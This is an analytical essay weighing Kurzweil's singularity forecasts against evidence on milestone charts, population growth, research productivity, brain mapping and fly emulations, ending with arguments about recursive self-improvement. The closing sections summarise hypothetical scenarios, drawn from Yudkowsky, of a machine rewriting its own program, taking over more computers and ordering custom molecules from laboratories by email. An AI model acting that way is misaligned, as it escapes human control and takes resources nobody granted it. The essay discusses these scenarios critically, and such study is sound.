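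Kurzweil told both men that a chart with two logarithmic axes should not be extended into the future. In his reply to Kelly, he wrote that such a chart shows only past acceleration. A forecast, he said, requires a linear time axis and a logarithmic scale for the quantity measured, as well as a check that the technology isn't about to reach its limits. He pointed to another chart in his book, which he had described to Drum as showing how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone. But that chart covers little more than a century, and people may adopt new devices faster simply because they have become richer.

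He is right that the line cannot be extended into the future, because the axis counts years before the present. But Drum extended it over thirty years that had already happened. If the line described the past, it should have fit those years too. It implies that major inventions were arriving every week by 2005, and they were not.

Kelly's objection needs some qualification as well. Thirty events spread evenly over four billion years would give a flat line on this chart, so it can show that there was no acceleration. And if the process has a fixed singular date, a chart drawn long before that date will look different from one drawn close to it. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to a version of Kurzweil's milestones and found that they speed up hyperbolically, not exponentially:

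milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This is singular growth, in which the average wait between milestones is about half the time left until 2029. The formula gives roughly one milestone every thousand years around the year 29, one every century around 1829, and one every eighteen months in 2026. It also implies that a chart drawn in 1800 would have levelled off at a wait of about 110 years. Franklin would have got Kelly's straight line only by filling his list with events from his own lifetime.

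Korotayev's curve fits almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The wait after an event can't be longer than the time since it happened, so the two quantities he compares aren't independent. The singular date also depends on the last few milestones, because for an event ten thousand years ago, counting back from 2005 or 2029 makes almost no difference. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion and thinks the date more likely marks the point at which development begins to slow.

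A more serious problem is how people choose the milestones. Historians know far more about the last two centuries than about any two centuries of the Stone Age, so recent events are more likely to be chosen. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noted that the intervals between notable historical events seem to shrink exponentially, then asked whether this is just a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past (*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*).

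Kurzweil's list shows how this can happen. The biological part narrows from mammals to primates, then to apes, the human family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. A list of the ever smaller groups containing a particular beetle species would also tend to bunch up towards the present. Kurzweil's list also counts the personal computer and the Cambrian explosion as one event each.

Kurzweil answers that the line doesn't depend on his choices, because fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan show the same trend. This rules out a bias peculiar to Kurzweil but not one shared by the compilers, who all looked back from roughly the same time. Two of the lists come from the physicist Theodore Modis, who also grouped the events into 28 milestones that Kurzweil presents as further support.

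In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that an exponential trend through the milestones would require more of them in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he adds that such a trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. An S-curve puts the next one around 2033. But someone else could easily nominate milestones for the three earlier years, because there is no agreed test for what counts as one.

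Modis also argues that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The two curves differ by only 15 per cent when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, so a trend can look exponential until it has only about a sevenfold increase left. Kurzweil answers that new paradigms replace the ones that flatten out. Modis replies that a series of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which must also flatten out. That may be true, but the early part of a curve doesn't show how high the ceiling is. In 2005, Modis forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent of the population. By 2024, about two-thirds of the world's people were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

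The chart still supports the weaker claim that technical change has sped up since the Stone Age and that technology changes much faster than genes do. Stone tools changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, and a bias towards recent events is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with the last two hundred years. The chart can't show that the acceleration was smooth, that biology and technology follow a single law, or that the acceleration is still going on.

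### Population and technology

Population gives a better test of long-run acceleration because nobody has to decide which events matter. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger population makes technology advance faster. The economist Kremer (1993) modeled and tested this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people therefore produce ideas twice as fast, and everyone can benefit from them because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If g is research productivity per person and p is the population, technology grows at a rate of gp. He also assumes that for most of history better technology increased the population rather than incomes, since population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. The population's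 growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year afterwards (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

The figures in the table come from Kremer's data and broadly follow the prediction until the 1960s, with interruptions such as the Black Death. The early estimates are rough, but errors would have to be enormous to account for a rise this large. A trend over time could have some other cause, so Kremer compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of the Old World, the Americas and Australia before Columbus. Those that started with more people had faster growth in both technology and population.

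Economic output is harder to use as evidence. Hanson (2000) explains that the economic historian Brad De Long filled gaps in his estimates of world output with a formula based on population growth. Acceleration in those figures is therefore not evidence independent of population growth.

The pattern ended after the 1960s, as population growth slowed to less than 1 per cent a year. Growth in world output also slowed, from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2000s and 2010s, according to World Bank figures. Kremer can explain the fall in population growth, because he expects people to have fewer children once they become rich enough. Technology then raises incomes without adding many people, so it does less to increase the number of inventors.

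He also discusses a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, which allows existing technology to help or hinder further progress:

dA/dt = gpAᵠ

Here A is the level of technology. Kremer's simple model sets φ at 1, so a constant number of people can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Jones thought φ was below 1, because productivity growth had not sped up after the Second World War even though the population had grown a great deal. If φ is below 1 and the number of people stays the same, technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls. Steady growth then requires a growing number of researchers.

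Even so, progress can accelerate when φ is below 1 and ideas get harder to find, as long as new technology lets the population grow enough to supply more people to look for them. Kremer works out the case where φ is 0, meaning each person adds the same absolute amount to technology however much already exists. If technology still increases the population as it did before 1960, the population's growth rate keeps rising, in proportion to the population raised to a power of about two-thirds.

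### How much research progress takes

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists, measures how much harder ideas have become to find. For Moore's law, they compared the growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors grew by a fairly steady 35 per cent a year. Sustaining that rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

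Kurzweil's model has no term for this. It assumes that the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources that go into research, so an 18-fold increase in resources should have cut the doubling time for chip density from two years to six weeks. Bloom and his colleagues also found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halved about every thirteen years.

Each doubling now adds far more transistors than a doubling in 1971 did, so each researcher today adds more transistors than their predecessors did. But Kurzweil's law is about doubling times, and even keeping those constant took many more researchers. Their number can't keep growing like this forever if the population stops growing, unless machines do more of the research.

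Progress outside computing may have slowed as well. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubts that technology now changes faster than ever, and points to how much change people saw between the 1880s and the 1960s. Electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics all came into wide use in those years. This evidence has the same weakness as the milestone chart, since somebody has to choose which changes count, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

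Kurzweil has made a similar point about AI. In 2017 Kelly asked him for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and published part of his reply. Kurzweil wrote that AI improves by levels, like the layers of the brain's cortex, and that each new level requires exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Since both were improving exponentially, he wrote, "we can expect to add levels linearly". Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, because exponentially growing effort produces only linear gains.

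If each level of intelligence takes a thousand times as much computing power as the last, and computing power doubles every year, a new level arrives about every ten years. That would still be important if one more level made as much difference as the one between apes and people. But the pace stays steady only if computing power grows at a plain exponential rate. Under the double exponential growth that Kurzweil's law predicts, the levels would arrive faster and faster.

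## Reverse-engineering the human brain

Extra computing power produces intelligence only if someone has a suitable program to run on it, and Kurzweil expected to find much of that program in the brain. In his May 2006 reply to Kelly, he forecast that within about twenty years people would work out how the brain's several hundred regions process information. This step was supposed to send the growth of intelligence into "hyper drive". The twenty years ended in May 2026. Neuroscientists can explain much about the retina and the early stages of vision but have no comparable account of most other regions.

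### Kurzweil's reasoning

Kurzweil's case depended on better brain scanners. He admitted in 2006 that brain research had not been a major source of AI methods until very recently, because scanners had not been sharp enough to show what happens inside the brain. He thought scanners were now improving exponentially, like computers.

He also estimated the computing power needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does without imitating every cell. One example in *The Singularity Is Near* was a program that located sounds about as well as people do, using 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions it copied hold roughly a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so a whole brain would need about 10¹⁴. His other examples gave estimates of up to 10¹⁶, and he used the highest to be cautious.

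Computers have reached that figure. The eight chips in a single Google virtual machine of 2023 perform about 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second. Kurzweil credits one such machine with 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, but Google gave that number for a whole cluster of them. More detailed copies of the brain would need more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the firing of every neuron in a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and simulating the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches about 10²². Large clusters now exceed the lower estimate too, so a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why the forecast failed.

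### Whether a small genome means a simple brain

Kurzweil thought reverse-engineering the brain was manageable because he took the genome to contain the brain's design, and the genome can be compressed from about 800 million bytes to between 30 and 100 million. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list. In *One Half an Argument*, an earlier essay on Edge, he concluded that the genome must instead specify processes that start out random and then organize themselves.

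In August 2010 he gave a talk, and press reports said he claimed that half of a 50-million-byte genome describes the brain, which would come to about a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, replied angrily in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the design of the brain is not in the genome at all. Myers argued that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and some rules about when to use them, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another. His example was RHEB, a protein with only 184 amino acids. Its sequence doesn't reveal what it does in the brain. Biologists had to find that out by experiment, and they can't explain it without describing several other proteins that RHEB acts on.

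The neurologist Steven Novella made a related objection in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), that brains need input to develop. The visual cortex doesn't organize properly without signals from the eyes, and a child who never hears or sees a language doesn't acquire one. Some of the information in a working brain therefore comes from the body and the world.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, which can't be done without studying the brain itself. He said the size of the genome only limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its surroundings, and that the brain is very repetitive, with one small circuit in the cerebellum occurring about ten billion times. Novella replied that the brain has already interacted with its surroundings at every stage of development. He and Myers also denied that the circuits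 are simply repeated, since each copy has its own connections and the connections matter.

Kurzweil is right that such a limit exists, as it does for the output of any computer program. But the genome is only one input, and a full description would also have to include the egg cell that reads it, the chemistry that folds its proteins, and everything the senses later provide. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that all the software running on it must be simple.

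A short description can also be very hard to find, and hard to understand once found. The full human genome has been available since 2022, but nobody has worked out from it how a person recognizes a face. Some of the obstacles Myers listed have been overcome. He wrote that nobody could predict from a protein's sequence how it folds, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins. He also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to derive everything a protein does from its sequence, and nobody can do so now.

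By 2013 Kurzweil had a simpler theory of the brain. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the whole neocortex, the outer layer that handles most complex thought in mammals, runs one algorithm. In his theory, the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons, and each module learns to recognize a pattern. If he is right, people would have to discover one method instead of several hundred. Some evidence for a shared algorithm comes from newborn ferrets. When researchers rerouted their visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to respond to images. However, Kurzweil's modules would contain about 30 billion neurons in total, almost twice the roughly 16 billion that Herculano-Houzel counted in the human cortex. Nor has anyone established what the shared algorithm is, if there is one.

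Myers's best criticism was that Kurzweil never specified how much people knew about the brain at the start, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it, so "exponential" had no definite meaning. Novella noticed that in 2010 Kurzweil was promising to reverse-engineer only the brain's "basic functions", a goal vague enough that he could claim success at any time. Kurzweil had also moved the date a little, telling Myers that reverse-engineering the brain would take two decades from 2010, or until 2030.

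Novella doubted that exponentially better tools would be enough, because some problems get exponentially harder. His example was speech recognition, where each small gain in accuracy seemed to take far more work than the last. That example is now weak, because large neural networks made speech recognition reliable within the following decade, without anyone first having to explain how the brain understands speech.

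### Brain maps

The most measurable progress since 2006 has been in connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and their connections. Scanners for living brains are much too coarse to make one, so researchers cut a dead brain into slices far thinner than a hair and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one picture to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

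| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 |
| Fruit fly, whole brain of a female | 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | about 84,000 | 523 million |
| Human, whole brain | not mapped | 86 billion | about 100 trillion |

The fly map came from FlyWire, a project led from Princeton, and the mouse map from MICrONS, a collaboration of more than 150 scientists. The MICrONS team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue. The tissue is about the size of a grain of sand and holds roughly 0.1 per cent of the mouse's neurons.

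In September 2026 a team from the Janelia Research Campus, Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The work took ten years and required 44 person-years of correcting the software's errors by hand, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 23 million person-years.

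Software will reduce that number, but storage is also a problem. Researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so its images would fill nearly two billion one-terabyte drives.

Very few people work on the problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). Adding neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software probably brings the total to no more than 5,000. By comparison, Kurzweil's 2024 book cites a count of about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners in 2017. A larger effort might have produced the human maps sooner, but a map is only a first step towards explaining how the brain works.

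### What the maps predict and what they leave out

Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model of the whole fly brain from the FlyWire map and published it in *Nature* in 2024. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks away over time. When a neuron that connects to it fires, its voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. Whether it rises or falls depends on which chemical the firing neuron probably releases. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. All the neurons follow the same rules, and none fires unless something stimulates it.

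This was enough to make some correct predictions. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and the team tested these predictions by using light to switch on the same neurons in living flies. The model also worked for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. These are short paths from a sense to a movement, where the wiring probably matters most.

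In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They knew the connections but not how each type of cell behaves, so they estimated the missing numbers by training the model to detect motion in videos. The model's neurons then behaved much like real ones, in agreement with 26 earlier studies. The wiring and a guess about the circuit's purpose were together nearly enough to determine what the cells do, though the wiring alone was not.

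The mouse data have produced more of a general rule about wiring than a working model. Neurons that respond to similar images are more likely to be connected, even after allowing for how close together they are. MICrONS researchers also built a network that accurately predicts how the mouse's neurons respond to new videos, but they trained it on recordings of the neurons' activity, without the wiring map.

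A connectome leaves out a great deal:

- how strong each synapse is, except as far as its size or the number of synapses suggests
- how easily each neuron fires
- how connections change as an animal learns
- hormones and other chemicals that drift between cells and change what a whole circuit does

The chemicals present in a neural circuit can matter as much as its wiring. In the stomach of a crab, about thirty neurons control the rhythm of chewing and filtering food. Neuroscientists have known their connections for decades, and the same connections produce quite different rhythms depending on which chemicals are present.

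Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm's 302 neurons for forty years, but they still can't predict its behaviour in general. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, for more than 23,000 pairs. The results often differed from what the wiring implied, partly because some signals travelled outside the synapses. If so few neurons are still this hard to understand, the twenty-year forecast for the human brain, which has 86 billion, was never close to coming true.

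### The simulated flies of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, rubbed its front legs together and drank from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that one of Eon's founders called this the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours. Such reports made it sound as if someone had already copied a whole animal's brain. The simulated brain was the model that Shiu, now a scientist at Eon, had published in 2024. Only the connection between the model and the body was new, and Eon had not released it for others to check when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared.

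One reason for caution about the video is that the 2024 map stops at the fly's neck, while the neurons that move the legs are in the nerve cord below. Something other than the map must therefore have turned the brain's signals into steps. The simulated body that Eon used, NeuroMechFly, comes with ready-made programs for walking, so a brain model attached to it could do little more than start, stop and steer. Futurism also repeats a claim that the model predicts movement with 95 per cent accuracy. Shiu's results were about which neurons become active in feeding and grooming, so they don't show that the model predicts what a fly does in general.

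Eon told reporters it would emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, more than 500 times as many as the fly model, and the MICrONS map covers only a small fraction of them.

The male fly map includes the nerve cord. Within days of its publication, hobbyists were using it to play video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A graduate student put the fly into Minecraft in two days with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he found didn't run the full loop from the fly's senses to its movements. The creator of the fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it had overlearned a single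 song and made little use of what it saw. Such demonstrations make the maps better known, but they aren't evidence that anyone understands the fly's brain.

### How AI developed instead

The AI systems of 2026 came from a method that requires no theory of how intelligence works. An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. Training consists of showing the network an example, measuring how wrong its answer is, and changing every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error:

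new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as that weight increases. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5, which it multiplies by the input. For an input of 2 it gives 1, but the right answer is 3. If the error is the square of the difference, the error is 4 and the slope is −8. With a step size of 0.05, the first correction raises the weight to 0.9 and the answer to 1.8, and a second brings the answer to 2.28. Training a modern language model adjusts many billions of weights at once in this way, mostly as the model predicts the next word in text that people have written. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error to find the slope for every weight.

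Kurzweil describes this history accurately in *The Singularity is Nearer*. He writes that early neural networks copied the brain only in a very abstract way because researchers devised them before anyone knew in detail how networks of real neurons are organized. He counts the approach's ability to "solve problems without understanding them" as an advantage. He says researchers largely ignored the approach until the mid-2010s, when computing had become cheap enough. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 2.8 billion.

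Researchers disagree about how much AI owes to neuroscience. The idea of a network of simple units came from a 1943 theory of how neurons might compute. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, use an arrangement that Kunihiko Fukushima took from studies of the visual cortex in cats. In *How to Make a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) gave the example of Mobileye, a system that warns drivers of a collision and draws partly on a model of vision by the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio. In 2017, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who trained as a neuroscientist, and three colleagues argued that ideas from the brain had repeatedly advanced the field.

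On the other side, the biologist Francis Crick pointed out in 1989 that real neurons don't seem able to do backpropagation, and researchers still disagree about whether the brain does anything equivalent. Google engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text faster. Poggio himself said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would take another round of basic research, which he expected to last at least twenty years. In November, Google demonstrated a network that could do it.

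On balance, researchers got the idea for the components of neural networks from the brain, and its example perhaps gave them the confidence to persist, but hardly any of the recent gains came from new discoveries about it. Kurzweil's 2013 plan followed his theory of the cortex more closely. He wanted to train a digital neocortex one or two conceptual levels at a time by having it read the same documents repeatedly, whereas language models learn all their layers together.

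In one way, modern AI supports his argument about the genome. As with AlphaZero, the design is much shorter than the result. A programmer can define and train a small language model in under a thousand lines of code, while the weights of a large one fill hundreds of gigabytes. But researchers found the design by trial and error, and knowing it has not helped them much to understand how the trained network reaches its answers. Knowing the genome could likewise do little to explain how the brain works.

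Recently, AI has also helped brain research more than the reverse. Neural networks trace neurons through the microscope images, and the large brain maps of the 2020s would have been impossible without them.

### The cost of copying human thought

Kelly doubted in 2017 that anyone would make human-like thought in silicon. He said that believers in the singularity rely on a result in computer science which implies that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can. If thinking is computation, a computer can think. But the result assumes unlimited time and memory. In practice the material matters, because one machine may take a year to do what another does in a second. Kelly concluded that the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on something very like human tissue. That would be expensive, and the more the material resembled human tissue, the more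 sensible it would be to make a person instead, since that takes only nine months.

He added that simulations run faster than the things they simulate only because they leave something out. Adding detail slows them down, and a simulation of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body itself.

Kelly's argument is strong when applied to exact copies of the brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, while an eight-chip server that matches Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second uses up to 10,000 watts. If a faithful copy needed a million times more computing, as the more detailed estimate from 2008 suggests, it would use about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Mapping a human brain would add to the cost.

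The argument is much weaker against machines that do what people do by other means. Kelly made this point himself, noting that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A machine that doesn't think like a person can still write programs or prove theorems, and its cost depends on the method it uses, not on the cost of copying a brain. It also doesn't follow that silicon must be slower, because chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

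Kurzweil has moved towards this position without quite saying so. In 2006 he already accepted that the brain was not the only source of methods for AI, and he described reverse-engineering it as something like a proof that the software would exist within a couple of decades. He still expects human-level AI by 2029, but now bases this on the progress of neural networks and language models. He describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex. This is a claim about what the networks can do, since nobody derived them from a complete account of the brain.

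The order of events has also changed since the reply to Kelly. In the 2024 book, AI passes the human level first and then helps engineers connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s. On this route, the speed of progress depends on how much AI systems can help build better AI systems, and no longer on understanding the brain.

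## Recursive self-improvement: the argument and the objections

The idea that machines could take over the design of better machines is forty years older than Kurzweil's book. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He needed only three sentences. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

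1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. If people designed the first such machine, it could design one better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same, and so could its successors.

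Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which later writers often omit.

Good thought such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, and had earlier guessed 1978 (Good 1962). Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so only his forecast is still open. The missed dates are a reason to distrust the forecasters, but they don't refute the argument, since none of its steps contains a date.

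Step 4 doesn't quite follow, because thousands of engineers design a computer together, and a machine that was better than each of them individually might still be worse than all of them combined. Copying the machine would probably close this gap, since its owner could run as many copies as the available hardware allowed. Step 5 has a bigger problem. Even if a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, the argument shows only that each machine improves on the last, not how large the improvements are or how long they take.

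### Why each step might be faster than the last

Vinge argued that the steps should get shorter. People can test ideas in their heads, which he thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such tests much faster would have a similar advantage over people, and could build their own successors in less time than people took to build them.

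He doubted that speed alone would be enough for the most dramatic outcome. He imagined a dog's mind running on a very fast computer and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" In the case of failure, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. Clock speeds did level off around 2005, but mainly because of heat, and the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

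The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a version of the argument based on speed in 1985, and Yudkowsky's 1996 essay contains a short one. Suppose it takes two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once machines as capable as people do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The waits add up to four years:

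2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so this growth is singular. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop it at some limit, but sees no reason to think that human minds are close to that limit. He adds that if each generation were twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within the same four years.

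### The premise that decides the matter

Chalmers set out the argument in three stages. People will build AI, which he defines as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person. AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others.

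Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make it. Some methods can't be extended to produce anything more intelligent. Human reproduction is one, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain is another, because a more exact copy only gets closer to the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the learning method or train for longer.

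The final stage relies on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this claim the proportionality thesis, and the table shows how much depends on it. Each column starts with a machine whose intelligence is 1 and whose first successor is 10 per cent more intelligent.

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain of 10% divided by the generation number | Gain that halves every time |
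|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |

With steady gains, intelligence passes 100 in the 49th generation, but if each gain is half the one before, it never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Similarly, the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2. Good's argument establishes only that each machine is more intelligent than the one before, which is true in every column.

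The values in the middle column never level off, but they take about 620 generations to double. They follow almost the same curve as the fitness of Lenski's bacteria. Improvement can therefore continue forever and still be too slow to make much difference.

Chalmers doesn't need proportionate gains to continue for ever either. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10 per cent gains are enough. He thinks the gains might even grow, because small differences in ability can greatly affect what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is fairly weak support, because it compares people who lived at the same time and faced the same problems, whereas the thesis is about whether later improvements are harder to find than earlier ones. Chalmers considers diminishing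 returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In 2012 he replied to 26 articles about his paper, and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this premise.

### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest case for large gains. It treats self-improvement as an investment, in which a machine uses some of its thinking to get better at thinking. The outcome depends on how much extra thinking this produces.

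He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerge late. Had the reaction reached 1.0006 without those, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each round takes can therefore matter as much as the return on it. (Yudkowsky uses the reactor to explain the mathematics and doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium.)

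He describes three possible outcomes:

- In a fizzle, k is below 1. Suppose improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work, because the easy discoveries run out. Taking logarithms to base 2, a thousand units of work produce 9.97 units of improvement. Putting those back into the work raises the total to 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In a combustion, k is slightly above 1. No single machine matters much beside a world economy of billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually as machines do more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
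- In an explosion, k is well above 1 and each round is short. A machine rewrites its own program or takes over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Even the middle outcome would be unprecedented, since Hanson expected the world economy to double in anything from a month to a year.

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, partly because of human evolution. If each improvement in brains had been exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take ten times as long. He admits that this is very simplified. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work selection did, and nobody can measure how much more capable each species was. The comparison also lacks feedback, because the larger brains that selection produced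 played no part in designing their successors.

His other main argument is that a machine could use its gains to make its own mind larger and faster, so its progress should be faster than that of human societies. Farming, science and computers all made further progress easier for people, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. This contrast is a good reason to expect a difference, but how large it would be depends on the original question of how hard better programs are to find.

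In Yudkowsky's scenario, after the easy improvements run out, the machine is intelligent enough to predict the structure of proteins, and it uses this skill to order custom molecules from laboratories by email. He gave the skill as an example of what an advanced general intelligence could do, but AlphaFold, a specialized program, has since done much the same prediction for single proteins. It did so without any self-improvement beforehand, and no intelligence explosion followed.

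### Whether people could start the process

One kind of objection is that machines couldn't keep improving at all, and another is only that they wouldn't improve quickly. Kelly raised the first kind in a 2006 essay on The Technium. He divided minds into three types. A Type 1 mind can imagine a different intelligence but can't build even a copy of itself. A Type 2 mind can build a copy but nothing substantially smarter. A Type 3 mind can build a smarter mind that can also build a smarter one. An explosion needs Type 3 minds, and Kelly wrote that people merely assume their own minds are of this type. He pointed out that a chimpanzee is much smarter than an ant but can't make a mind smarter than its own.

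Kelly is right to call it an assumption that people are Type 3, since nobody has shown it. But a mind doesn't have to understand a greater intelligence to produce one. Natural selection involves no understanding, yet it produced people. Engineers likewise trained AlphaZero to play chess better than any of them could, without knowing what play at that level looked like. Unlike chimpanzees, people can set up such a process. But AlphaZero doesn't meet the harder half of Kelly's definition, that a smarter machine must also be better at making the next one, because it can't design anything.

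One objection is that there may be little room above human intelligence. Kelly argued in 2017 that every other physical quantity, including temperature and speed, is finite, so intelligence is probably finite too. He asked why people couldn't already be at the maximum, or a short way below it. But a finite limit can be very far away. The speed of light is a finite limit, and it is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. The human brain also had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

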